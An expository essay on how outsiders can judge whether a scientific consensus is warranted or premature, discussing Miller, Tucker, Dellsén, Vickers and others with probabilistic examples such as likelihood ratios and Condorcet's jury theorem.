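# How to tell warranted from premature consensus in research fields

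## What does it mean for a research field to agree too soon?

A scientific consensus is the very wide acceptance, among the researchers of a field, of a claim or research agenda. People outside science rely on it heavily. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US National Institutes of Health write consensus statements to give authoritative answers to disputed questions, and courts appeal to consensus when expert witnesses contradict each other. These uses assume that agreement among people who know a subject is a sign that they are right. The Roman physician Galen made a similar assumption when he took the constant quibbling of philosophers, which he did not see among mathematicians, as proof that philosophers lacked knowledge. John Stuart Mill was more suspicious of agreement, and held that people need dissent to correct their wrong views and to justify their right ones.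 The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks when an outsider who cannot independently check a claim may infer that it is true because a field agrees on it.

A research field agrees too soon when it settles on a view before the evidence can distinguish that view from its serious rivals, perhaps because the rivals have lost their funding or their advocates. A consensus is warranted when the evidence available at the time justifies it. From outside, a premature consensus can look much like a warranted one.

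### How many dissenters a consensus can bear

In *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker treats consensus as a fallible indicator of knowledge. He requires complete agreement within a community of experts, but not among all of humanity, since some people still deny that the earth is round. According to Miller, Tucker holds that a single dissenting expert is enough to prevent a consensus.

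Miller argues that consensus does not require unanimity. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but universities teach that it does, doctors treat patients on that basis, and the deniers struggle to get a hearing. It would be odd to say that no consensus exists. Miller also points out that large groups are almost never unanimous, however good their evidence, so unanimity is a poor test. If 100 researchers make up their minds independently and each is 95% likely to believe a claim, the chance that all 100 believe it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

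Another reason to side with Miller is that historical agreements that went wrong nearly always had a few dissenters. Under Tucker's rule, most of them were never consensuses, and there would be hardly any cases of premature consensus. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and Moore go further than Miller and argue that a unanimity standard does harm. They think a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority the others cannot simply dismiss improves that quality. Dellsén similarly argues that some disagreement among scientists about whether humans are causing global warming gives laypeople more reason to believe that they are.

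Miller attributes a consensus to a field when its institutions have absorbed the view and dissent has become marginal. This test identifies a consensus, but it doesn't show whether the dissenters became marginal because they lost the argument or because they never had the standing to make their case.

Establishing that a consensus exists can also take work. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* describes how the historian Naomi Oreskes classified abstracts of papers on global climate change and found none that were sceptical. Shwed and Bearman tried to avoid sorting papers by hand by using an algorithm that finds clusters in citation networks. They assumed that a citation more often signals agreement than disagreement. Bruggeman and colleagues objected that the clusters change when one separates approving citations from critical ones, a step that again requires sorting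 by hand.

### Agreeing on a claim, agreeing on an agenda

In Miller's account of agreement, which follows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, a group holds a view when its members jointly commit to letting it stand as the group's position. Individual members can still have private doubts. Among the eighteenth-century scientists who explained heat by an invisible fluid, caloric, some thought it was real and others regarded it as a useful device, but all of them reasoned with it.

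In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan made a different distinction, between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, and Laudan thought it rational to accept the theory with the best overall record of solving problems. Pursuing a theory means working on it. He thought the rate of recent progress mattered more for that choice, so a researcher could reasonably pursue a theory whose total record was still poor. In the early seventeenth century, Galileo's physics had solved far fewer problems than Aristotle's, but a scholar could sensibly spend a career on it without yet accepting it.

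Laudan's distinction also applies to whole fields. A field can agree on a claim, accepting it as true, or on an agenda, concentrating its work on one approach whether or not its members believe the approach is right. Only evidence can justify agreement on a claim, but cost, available instruments or society's needs can also justify an agenda. Miller notes in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* that philosophers find it much less controversial for social values to set research priorities than to play a part in validating hypotheses.

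A whole field needs stronger reasons to commit to one approach than a single researcher does. Colleagues of a researcher who backs a long shot are still working on everything else, but if everyone backs the same approach, nobody finds out how the others would have fared. After twenty years the favoured approach will have most of the results, textbooks and trained people, and a newcomer could easily mistake that for evidence that it is correct.

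### Too soon is different from wrong

Whether a consensus is warranted or premature depends on the evidence the field had when it agreed, not on whether the consensus later survived or collapsed. Either kind of consensus can turn out to be true or false.

The consensus that HIV causes AIDS is warranted and, as far as anyone can tell, true. Newtonian mechanics is the standard example of a warranted consensus on something false. Nineteenth-century physicists had excellent grounds for accepting it, and general relativity later superseded it. The example is imperfect because Newtonian mechanics is false only by a strict standard of truth. Its equations still work for bridges and most satellites, and Miller counts the theory as partially true.

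The consensus on the cause of peptic ulcers was both premature and false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors blamed ulcers on excess stomach acid. According to Miller, an influential 1954 paper by a prominent scientist named Palmer had supposedly refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, and that theory's defenders had too little status to reopen the matter. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to support the bacterial theory. He and Robin Warren won the 2005 Nobel Prize in Medicine for their work.

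A premature consensus can also be true, though real cases are hard to find, probably because researchers have little reason to revisit a question they got right. If doctors in 1954 had accepted the bacterial theory of ulcers on the word of one eminent colleague, they would have agreed too soon even though the theory was right.

This matters most for a current consensus, because nobody knows yet whether it will hold up. People can examine only the evidence and how the field came to agree.

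### Miller's four kinds of consensus

Miller sorts consensuses by what explains them. A knowledge-based consensus exists because the members of the field know the answer. A luckily true consensus is correct, but the same way of forming the view could easily have produced a false one. In a systematically misled consensus, something such as a shared prejudice or misleading evidence keeps leading researchers into error, and they have little or no chance of noticing on their own. Mere bias is milder, because people can sometimes overcome it by reflection. In what Miller calls a non-cognitive consensus, people agree for reasons other than knowledge and would have agreed whether or not the view was true.

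Miller then reasons by elimination. If luck, systematic error and ulterior motives all explain an agreement badly, knowledge is the best remaining explanation. He offers three conditions for deciding when that is so, which concern shared standards, varied evidence and social diversity. His kinds of agreement do not correspond exactly to warranted and premature consensus. Researchers whose evidence happens to support a false conclusion count as systematically misled in his scheme, but their agreement may be perfectly warranted.

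Miller's example of the non-cognitive kind is a case that Beatty reconstructed in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). In 1956, amid public alarm about fallout from bomb tests, the US National Academy of Sciences published *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation*. Leading geneticists drafted its section on heredity and presented themselves as agreeing that any dose of radiation causes some mutations, that almost all detectable mutations are harmful, and that the harm grows in proportion to the total dose.

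According to Beatty, this hid major disagreements about what range of exposure was safe. He identifies two reasons for hiding them. The geneticists feared that if they quarrelled in public, physicists would claim radiation safety as their own subject, and they believed the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty. Neither reason has any bearing on how much radiation is safe. The essay *Performing Anger* recounts a sharp dispute that same year between the geneticists H. J. Muller and James V. Neel, both members of the Academy's committee, over how to apply results from fruit flies to human beings. The dispute ended with a hastily called meeting at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, after which neither man had changed his views much.

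The published text only partly masked the geneticists' disagreement over numbers. It included an acknowledgment that they differed, and its estimates of the dose that would double the natural mutation rate ranged thirtyfold, from 5 to 150 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure). The report therefore seems to have contained two kinds of agreement. The geneticists may well have had a knowledge-based consensus that radiation causes harmful mutations, but their unity on how much exposure people could tolerate was largely for show, and readers had no easy way to tell the two apart.

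### The price of closing early and the price of waiting

A field that never agreed on anything would avoid premature consensus, but it would also fail to accept hypotheses that are true. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whose work Miller draws on, describes two risks in judging any hypothesis: accepting it when it is false and rejecting it when it is true. Reducing one risk raises the other. How much evidence to demand therefore depends on how serious each mistake would be, and Douglas thinks that standards should be higher where wrongly accepting a hypothesis would have grave consequences.

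Researchers closed the ulcer question too early, so patients took acid-reducing drugs continuously for a disease that a single course of antibiotics could cure. Staying open too long also harms people. If doctors had waited for the last HIV sceptic to give in, they would have withheld treatment from people who needed it. Some parties profit from delay. In *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, the anthropologist John Hawks describes the corporate interests that Oreskes called "merchants of doubt", which fund and promote studies contradicting mainstream results.

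The duplicated work and postponed decisions that come from agreeing too late are visible at once, while the loss from dropping a good rival stays hidden until somebody revives the rival. For that reason alone, one would expect fields to err towards agreeing too early. The danger is greater when a field agrees on a research agenda than when it agrees on a claim. Later evidence can correct a claim accepted too soon if somebody is still collecting that evidence, but a field that has settled too soon on one agenda may have nobody left to collect it.

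### "Consensus" or "convergence of evidence"?

In a 2025 editorial, Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, proposed that policymakers say "convergence of evidence" instead of "scientific consensus." By Hawks's account, Thorp thinks the public takes "consensus" to mean the result of an opinion poll, while scientists mean that independent lines of inquiry have led to the same conclusion. He cites the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who observes that opponents can discredit an appeal to consensus just by finding some scientists who disagree.

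The new wording does remove that weakness, since a lone dissenter doesn't change the evidence. *There Is No Shortcut to Saying What You Mean* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, explains that it also makes clear that the conclusion rests on more than social pressure and would stand even if someone silenced the scientists promoting it. The wording also holds speakers to a higher standard, since they ought to be able to name the evidence that converged. Mills (2021) complains in *Manufacturing Consensus* that for over a year the public heard of a scientific consensus that Covid had a natural origin, when no such consensus had ever existed. A claim of convergence would at least have invited people to ask what was converging.

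Hawks doubts that the change would help much. Scientists who speak of convergence usually mean convergence within one discipline, where the same advisers trained everyone, the same agencies pay for the work and the same reviewers judge it. Results can converge there because everyone chose similar tests. He prefers "consilience", a word coined by the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell for agreement between different kinds of evidence.

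Thorp's wording, "convergence of evidence," also leaves out whether the trustworthy experts agree, which laypeople need to know. Most of them cannot weigh the evidence on a scientific question. As *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* argues, they mostly decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe. Nor does the wording apply to a field that has agreed only on what to work on. It seems better to keep both terms, "consensus" for the agreement and "convergence" for one possible reason to trust it.

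### Four candidate markers

A marker is an observable feature of a consensus that is more common when the consensus is warranted than when it is premature. Scientists and philosophers have proposed many, and four recur:

- Independent lines of evidence: different methods give the same answer, and an error in one would not make an error in another more likely.
- Successful predictions: researchers used the theory to predict something that had played no part in building it, and the prediction came true.
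- Exhausted alternatives: the field gave the serious rivals a proper test, and they failed it.
- No sufficient social cause: nothing in the field's funding, careers or loyalties would have produced the same agreement whatever the evidence had been.

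## When is agreement among researchers evidence that they are right?

A consensus supports a claim to the extent that the field would have been less likely to reach it if the claim were false. Probability theory gives this idea an exact form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(consensus if the claim is true) / P(consensus if the claim is false)

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are those an outsider would give the claim before learning that the field agrees, and the posterior odds are those the outsider should give it afterwards. Statisticians call the fraction on the right the likelihood ratio.

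Suppose an outsider thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. If the field would agree on the claim with probability 0.8 were it true and 0.1 were it false, the likelihood ratio is 8. The posterior odds are then 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. Now suppose the field would agree with probability 0.6 even if the claim were false, perhaps because everyone in it trained in the same few laboratories. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.33 and the probability to about 0.57, so the outsider learns very little from the agreement. The probability of agreeing on a true claim is 0.8 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely the field is to agree on a false one.

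How strongly agreement supports a claim depends only on the ratio. A quarrelsome field that would agree on a true claim with probability 0.4 and on a false one with probability 0.05 also has a ratio of 8, so its rare agreements deserve as much weight as those in the first example. Miller points out that people who know the answer may still fail to agree, because they misunderstand each other, communicate badly or dislike each other. In such a field, the absence of a consensus is only weak evidence against a claim.

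Agreement also tends to be stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. Researchers who are wrong about a yes-or-no question all give the same answer, whereas those who are wrong about a question with dozens of possible answers should disagree with each other, unless something steers them towards the same mistake.

Agreement on a research agenda is usually little evidence that the agenda is right. Researchers are about as likely to agree on a wrong agenda as a right one, because either way they have reason to crowd into the approach with the best instruments or the most funding.

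Nobody can look up the probability that a field would have agreed on a falsehood, but most of the criteria philosophers have proposed for trusting a consensus are, in effect, ways of judging when that probability is low.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of people comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose each judge on a panel is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the judges err independently. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority on a panel of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority on a panel of 101 about 98%.

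Independence means that one judge's mistake does not make another judge's mistake more likely. Without it, the extra judges may add nothing. If 11 of the 101 judges judge independently and the other 90 adopt the majority view of those 11, the panel is right only 75% of the time. If all of them copy one person, it is right 60% of the time.

The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Scientists are surely better than that on most questions in their field, but not necessarily when the available evidence is misleading. Before the 1980s, for example, accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Asking more doctors who had learned the same physiology would not have helped. Miller concludes that the theorem is hard to apply to real cases, because it is unclear when its two conditions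 hold or even how to tell.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman applied a similar idea to individual experts. According to Miller, Goldman held that a second expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the expert is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. Disciples who repeat whatever their guru believes add no evidence beyond the guru's word. Goldman therefore wanted experts to reach their views at least partly independently, though he counted someone who hears a claim and thinks critically about it as partly independent.

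Miller rightly objects that scientists also gain from depending on each other. They criticise each other's reasoning and divide up the work, and large groups that do this seem to get better results than isolated individuals. But this doesn't make the disciples' agreement good evidence, because colleagues can pass on each other's errors as well as catch them. An outsider needs to know which happened more often in the field.

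### Can a few dissenters strengthen a consensus?

Scientific communities often agree far more closely than the independent judges in Condorcet's jury theorem would. If 101 such judges are each right 60% of the time, they typically split about 61 to 40, and the chance that all of them are right is less than one in 10^22. When researchers agree almost completely on a hard question, either each of them is right much more than 60% of the time or they have influenced each other.

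In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén argues that a consensus that a non-negligible minority of experts rejects or doubts is often stronger evidence for a layperson than unanimity, where virtually no expert disagrees. His argument rests on the possibility that researchers agree because they influence each other. For example, in the early twentieth century the French physicist René Blondlot claimed to have discovered a form of radiation called N-rays. Several other French physicists then reported seeing N-rays, presumably because of Blondlot's eminence, and the theory became widely accepted among physicists in France. Dellsén also cites psychological experiments in which people conformed most when the majority was unanimous, and much less once anybody dissented.

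His argument uses a hypothesis he calls Groupthink, under which, once a majority had formed, virtually all the remaining experts adopted its opinion without looking at the evidence. If this is true, those later experts add no support for the theory. One would expect Groupthink to produce unanimity, whereas a group with some dissenters probably did not engage in it. Unanimity therefore strengthens the case for the theory because more experts accept it, but weakens the case by raising the suspicion that many of them were just following. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers.

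In Dellsén's illustration there are 100 experts, and the layperson already knows that at least 51 of them accept the theory. The layperson gives Groupthink a probability of only 1%. Without Groupthink, each of the other 49 experts judges independently, accepting the theory with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio for any final count of supporters is then

[g × P(count if Groupthink) + (1 − g) × P(count if true, no Groupthink)] / [g × P(count if Groupthink) + (1 − g) × P(count if false, no Groupthink)]

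where g is the probability of Groupthink. With his assumptions, support for the theory peaks when 95 of the 100 experts accept it. Full agreement provides only about as much support as a count of 86.

Unanimous agreement can be weaker evidence than near-unanimous agreement, because independent experts who are each right 90% of the time rarely all agree. Suppose 51 of 100 such experts accept a theory. If the theory is true, the chance that all of the other 49 accept it too is about 0.6%, while the chance that exactly 44 of them do, for a total of 95, is about 18%. Even a 1% suspicion of groupthink is therefore enough to make it a serious alternative explanation for unanimity.

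The result is sensitive to how reliable the experts are, which is easy to check by changing that number. Suppose, for illustration, that Groupthink leads to complete agreement 20% of the time and to exactly 95 supporters 5% of the time. Leaving the rest of the model alone, the likelihood ratios come out as follows:

| Chance that each independent expert judges correctly | 95 of 100 accept | 100 of 100 accept |
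|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 370 | about 4 |
| 99% | about 1.2 | about 300 |

If experts are right 99% of the time, the ranking reverses. They would usually be unanimous even without groupthink, and five dissenters would be hard to explain. An outsider who saw five would do better to suspect that the question is harder than it looked.

Dellsén accepts a limit of this kind. He excludes questions on which we no longer have any plausible reason to think scientists fallible, such as the rough shape of the earth or the bacterial cause of tuberculosis. But 99% reliability falls well short of that standard, and many textbook claims must lie between his example and the shape of the earth. His argument works best for theories that are new, speculative or backed by little evidence, where unanimity is most suspicious because we would expect independent people to disagree.

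Another difficulty is that dissent can have causes other than independent thought. Dellsén applies his argument even to individual sceptics whom opponents of climate science have found and promoted. He proves that, when independent experts have a negligible chance of agreeing so widely on a false theory, a consensus with dissent is stronger evidence than unanimity exactly when

P(dissent if true, no Groupthink) / P(unanimity if true, no Groupthink) > P(dissent if Groupthink) / P(unanimity if Groupthink)

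In the 90% example the left side is about 32, so the argument still holds when some dissent is manufactured. Five dissenters would be a good sign even if Groupthink were ten times as likely to leave five as to leave none. But if a wealthy industry keeps a few sceptics on its payroll whatever the evidence, unanimity becomes almost impossible with or without Groupthink, and we can't learn from those sceptics' presence how the other experts made up their minds.

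A small amount of dissent on an uncertain question is reassuring if the dissenters have no outside reason to dissent. But unanimity is not generally a warning sign.

### Would anything else have produced the agreement?

In *The epistemic significance of consensus*, Tucker also compares how probable a consensus is if the members of a group share knowledge with how probable it is on each competing explanation. He argues that the difference between these probabilities grows when the consensus is uncoerced, "uniquely heterogeneous" and large. Soviet biologists, for instance, risked being sent to the Gulag if they refused to support Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation, so their agreement was worthless as evidence.

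The main condition is unique heterogeneity, which means that no part of the group shares a property other than knowledge, such as an ideology, a financial interest or a patron, that could explain why its members agree. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment. If the members of a test group share only the treatment, the treatment probably caused the effect. Likewise, if people who agree share only knowledge, knowledge probably caused the agreement. He wants the group to be large because a few very different people could easily agree by accident.

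The philosopher Miriam Solomon holds that researchers often agree because unrelated influences happen to lead them to the same view. Tucker considers this improbable, since many different biases would all have to favour that view. He multiplies the chances to show that if five subgroups with different biases each have a 50% chance of adopting a particular view, the chance that all five do is about 3%.

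Miller replies that the individual chances may be high. With five subgroups at 90% each, the chance of full agreement is 59%, and a field can have a consensus without full agreement. He argues that this is roughly what happened with ulcers. Palmer's prestige, the accepted physiology of the stomach and drug companies' interest in their patented antacids were largely unrelated, but all favoured the acid theory. Miller's handbook survey gives an example from outside science: leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic doctrines but all reject homosexuality, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

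This objection weakens Tucker's condition but doesn't make it useless, because a mixed group is still less likely than a uniform one to agree on a falsehood. But anyone applying the condition has to check which answer each group's interests favor, since members who differ in many ways may still have interests that favor the same answer.

Miller's own proposal has three conditions, each a matter of degree. The condition about shared standards, which he calls social calibration, requires that people who appear to agree are agreeing about the same thing. As a counterexample, Miller gives the document that a United Nations conference on population and development produced in Cairo in 1994. According to the sociologist Saul Halfon, the delegates standardised their demographic data but left terms such as "women's empowerment" and "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so very different groups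 could act as if they agreed.

Researchers can meet this condition without sharing a whole picture of the world. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all represent quantum states with the same mathematics and test the theory against experiment in the same way. Miller concludes that their consensus covers only the theory's empirical content.

The condition of apparent consilience of evidence is met when varied lines of evidence all seem to support the view and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Miller looks for different methods, not just different people, because people from different backgrounds sometimes use the same method and could repeat the same error.

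Miller settles for the appearance of consilience because scientists have no agreed way to combine evidence of different kinds. Many doctors rank a randomised trial above an observational study, and a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) above a single trial. Yet people who apply that ranking differently can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Scientists therefore have to use judgment, and Miller thinks their social and professional backgrounds shape it, so he adds social diversity as a separate condition.

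### Does evidence make diversity unnecessary?

Miller uses a thought experiment to test whether social diversity adds anything. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Epidemiologists find no significant correlation between the two, and chemists find that smoke becomes less carcinogenic as it reacts with the open air. These different kinds of study seem to share no doubtful assumption. Then it emerges that tobacco companies paid for all of the research, directly or indirectly.

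Miller thinks that knowledge no longer best explains the agreement. The companies may have rewarded leading researchers for producing convenient results, which then convinced everyone else. He would want the consensus to include publicly funded scientists and non-smokers before trusting it. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the discovery about funding raises the probability that the field would have agreed even if passive smoking were dangerous, as in the earlier example, where the probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6. The discovery removes most of the support that the agreement seemed to give, but it does not show that passive smoking is dangerous.

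The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that evidential conditions are enough. As Miller describes his position, a field should meet three conditions on the way to a consensus:

- Inclusivity: the field considers all the available evidence.
- Constraint: its procedures limit how far people can differ in assessing a hypothesis.
- Evidential complexity: it judges the evidence by several relevant criteria.

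Stegenga accepts that socially diverse groups tend to do better on inclusivity and evidential complexity, but he sees diversity only as a means to those ends. He and Miller disagree most sharply about constraint. Miller thinks a field needs diverse members to stop people from reading the evidence however they like. Stegenga thinks more rigorous methods of assessment can prevent this, and that too much diversity hinders constraint because people with very different assumptions will read the same evidence differently.

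A defender of Stegenga has a good reply to the tobacco case, which is that the fault always lies somewhere in the evidence and the funding is only a sign of it. If the companies buried unfavourable studies, the field never considered all the evidence and so failed on inclusivity. If researchers chose tests that were unlikely to find harm, a rigorous assessment would have rated those tests lower.

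That reply may well be correct, but it only helps people who can inspect the evidence. Buried studies are hard for outsiders to detect, but journals and court cases often reveal who funded the research. Miller's condition is therefore more practical for an outsider deciding whether to trust a field. Stegenga's conditions come closer to what matters for a panel of experts with access to the raw data and the unpublished trials. Such a panel could in principle judge an industry-funded result to be sound.

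Another limitation of purely evidential accounts is that they leave open how much the agreement itself is worth to people who can't check the evidence. Oreskes, as Miller reports, trusts the consensus on climate change because the theory behind it has inductive support, successful predictions, a record of surviving attempts to refute it, agreement between different kinds of evidence, and explanatory power. Miller observes that a theory with all of these would deserve belief even if only a minority of scientists accepted it. These criteria are a good way to assess a theory, but anyone who can check whether a theory meets them hardly needs to know what the majority thinks.

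The tobacco example also supports less than Miller sometimes concludes from it. It shows that a consensus should include people without the interest that threatens to distort it. Miller also wants broader diversity, including men and women and people of different ethnic groups, to guard against unsuspected influences, much as randomisation in a clinical trial guards against unknown confounders. The comparison somewhat overstates the protection diversity gives, because randomisation balances unknown factors by chance, and the members of a scientific field are nothing like a random sample. Still, historical cases support Miller. For example, the anthropologist Emily Martin argued that biologists long overlooked the egg's active part in fertilisation because they pictured it as a sleeping beauty waiting for its prince.

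### Rules for argument

Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, looks at how a community argues instead of who belongs to it. In Miller's summary, she requires a community to provide public venues for criticism, respond to that criticism, publicly recognise standards for judging theories, and decide who gets a hearing only by intellectual ability and relevant expertise. She thinks researchers always rely on background assumptions when they move from data to theory, and that a community discovers the biased ones through criticism from people with different assumptions. If a community follows these norms, a false claim should have trouble becoming the consensus.

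Ulcer researchers seem to have broken at least the last of these norms, since they apparently gave more weight to the low status of the bacterial theory's supporters than to their arguments. An outsider using Longino's list could have found reason for doubt in the 1970s without knowing any gastroenterology.

Goldman objects that creationists who run their own peer-reviewed journal might satisfy a loose reading of the norms, while evolutionary biologists who ignore creationists might fail a strict one. Solomon and Alan Richardson add that scientists have gained knowledge without following the norms. They also point out that people who are free to criticise a theory may not do so, which means a bad theory can survive for a long time in an open community. They conclude that the theory itself must also meet some standard. Miller thinks this objection casts doubt on every purely social account.

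Evidence about group discussion is also mixed, according to Miller. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas cites psychological studies in which critical public discussion converged on the truth. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and Solomon cite others in which discussion pushed groups towards more extreme views, and they would prefer to collect people's opinions separately and then combine them. Their advice fits Condorcet's theorem, which assumes independent judgments, but it gives members who have noticed a mistake no chance to explain it to the others.

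Longino's norms therefore seem more useful for spotting an unreliable consensus than for confirming a sound one. A community that punishes or ignores competent critics could easily have agreed on something false, but welcoming criticism makes a community more trustworthy only if competent critics have tried to refute the claim.

### A 95% threshold

The most ambitious proposal comes from the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022). *What is future-proof science?* argues that some scientific claims will last as long as science does, and that the best way to identify them is to look only at what scientists think, without weighing the evidence. Vickers counts a claim as "future-proof" if at least 95% of the relevant scientific community would call it a scientific fact and that community is large, international and diverse. He writes that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned.

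If he is right, the probability that such a community would agree on a falsehood is close to zero, so the likelihood ratio is enormous. The rule's wording helps keep that probability low because it asks about established facts. Scientists often work within a theory they would not call an established fact, so this question separates agreement on a claim from agreement on a research agenda better than counting who works on what.

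In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, a reply to three critics, Vickers stresses that he applies the rule to narrow claims. His book lists 30, including that smoking causes cancer and that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. He does not include everything scientists believe about cancer or evolution. Scientists may revise their account of how smoking causes cancer without giving up the claim that it does. Keeping the claims narrow is a sensible precaution, but it means they last partly because they are carefully worded.

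Vickers's critics worry most about diversity. Nicola Mößner asks when exactly a community is diverse enough, and David Harker thinks the rule needs precise measures of both consensus and diversity. Vickers answers that his criteria are sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that fails them may still be an established fact. He can therefore set the bar very high without having to find the exact point at which a community becomes diverse enough.

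That answer creates a problem for his historical evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely agreed on classical claims that later turned out to be false, which looks like a counterexample. Vickers excludes the case because the community was at least 99% male and made up of a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He says he is free to stipulate that this was not diverse enough. But if he can use the diversity clause to remove an inconvenient case after the outcome is known, the absence of counterexamples is much less impressive. He would also need to explain how the physicists' sex or wealth affected their views on space and time, because his criterion calls for diverse perspectives, and demographic variety is at best a rough guide to those.

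Vickers also doubts that a large and diverse community would have reached 95% agreement on the classical claims. He cites studies that found men more overconfident than women, but these studies, one of which was about stock investors, are weak evidence about Victorian physicists. Harker had argued that geologists could easily have been diverse enough and still have agreed that continents don't move. Vickers's other reply to such hypothetical cases is that no actual case has met his criteria and then failed.

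Excluding nineteenth-century physics creates a problem that these replies don't address. If that community was too narrow, so were nearly all scientific communities before the late twentieth century. The perfect record then covers only a few decades, which is little time for false claims to be exposed. The acid theory of ulcers lasted about thirty years, and Newtonian mechanics went more than two centuries without a successor. A clean record over a few decades is decent evidence that agreement of this kind rarely collapses quickly, but it can't show that such agreement will last forever.

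Inmaculada de Melo-Martín worries about circularity, because we seem to need future-proof claims to learn how much diversity is enough, and a measure of diversity to identify future-proof claims. Vickers replies that we can confirm some claims without consulting a consensus. For example, satellites now track continental drift, so we can check how diverse the community that accepted it was. This avoids the circularity, but it only lets us set the threshold for diversity using claims that someone has confirmed directly. We still have to assume that the same amount of diversity is enough for claims about the distant past or about unobservable particles.

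De Melo-Martín and Harker also doubt that anyone needs a category of established facts when "high confidence" would do. Vickers points out that climate scientists already use the category. In the Intergovernmental Panel's reports, they attach confidence levels to most findings but leave the label off when they consider something an established fact, and one of them has asked where the boundary with "very high confidence" lies. This shows that a clearer standard would be useful, but not that it should promise permanence. The critics have the stronger case on permanence, since no finite likelihood ratio can turn an open question into a certainty.

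Despite these objections, the rule has merit because an outsider can apply it without understanding the science, and it requires much more than a bare majority. It seems safer to treat a consensus that meets the rule as very strong evidence than as a guarantee.

### Counting scientific opinion

A 95% threshold is useful only if someone can measure opinion that precisely. As a rough check, Vickers suggests that laypeople see whether experts still debate a claim at the relevant conferences. He expects no debate if the claim is beyond reasonable doubt. But a premature consensus would easily pass this check too, since few gastroenterologists were probably debating whether bacteria cause ulcers in 1970.

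Vickers would prefer to ask scientists directly, and has been setting up an Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus to survey them on particular statements. He tried a small version in 2023 in a lecture to the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. Over 95% of the audience agreed that science has established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. He uses the result to argue that nearly everyone, including philosophers who are wary of claims to scientific truth, believes in some scientific facts. The result supports that point well enough, but it doesn't measure what virologists think, because the audience was at a philosophy conference.

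Some experts don't reply to surveys, which makes the level of agreement uncertain. Suppose an institute writes to 10,000 researchers, 3,000 answer, and 96% of those agree with a statement. Without information about the other 7,000, the share of all 10,000 who agree could be anywhere from 29% to 99%. The true figure is probably far above the lower end, but a modest difference between those who answer and those who don't could move a result across the 95% threshold. Chance adds further uncertainty. In a random sample of 1,000 from a large field, a result of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points.

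Counting papers avoids the problem of non-response, but it measures agreement among papers rather than among scientists. The familiar 97% figure for climate change comes from a 2013 study by John Cook and colleagues. Dellsén reports that, of the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed human-caused warming, 1.9% rejected it and 1.0% expressed uncertainty. A scientist who publishes ten papers therefore counts ten times, and an abstract that takes no position doesn't count.

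The wording of a survey question can also create or hide agreement. The sociologist Steve Fuller, whose argument Miller discusses, notes that pollsters don't check whether everyone understands a question in the same way, and that rephrasing it can change how much agreement they find. The word "fact" is especially risky because scientists differ in how willing they are to use it. Agreement in a survey could fall short of 95% because some respondents doubt the claim, or because some are unwilling to call any claim a fact.

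Counting precisely how many scientists agree would still leave the likelihood ratio unknown (how much more probable their agreement is if they are right than if they are wrong), because the count doesn't show what led them to agree. *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (Vickers, 2025) concerns surveys of this kind. Nobody has yet detected life beyond the earth, so scientists who believe it exists are mostly reasoning from the same few considerations, such as the enormous number of planets and how early life appeared on this one. If those considerations are misleading, surveying a thousand scientists instead of ten would not correct the error.

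## How can one tell whether lines of evidence are independent?

When two lines of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a method would support a claim with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, giving a ratio of 4. Support from an equally good independent method raises the ratio to 16, and support from a third raises it to 64. But if the second method relies on the same faulty calibration and always gives the same result as the first, the ratio stays at 4.

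In practice, one can list the errors that two methods could share and ask whether any of them would push both results in the same direction. Nobody can observe independence directly, because it concerns errors that nobody has found yet.

### Perrin's count of molecules

In the early 1900s, some chemists still refused to assume that atoms existed, because nobody had seen one. The French physicist Jean Perrin won most of them over by showing that many different methods gave about the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (about 18 grams of water, for instance). Sound methods have to agree on this number if molecules are real, but there is no reason they should if molecules are a convenient fiction.

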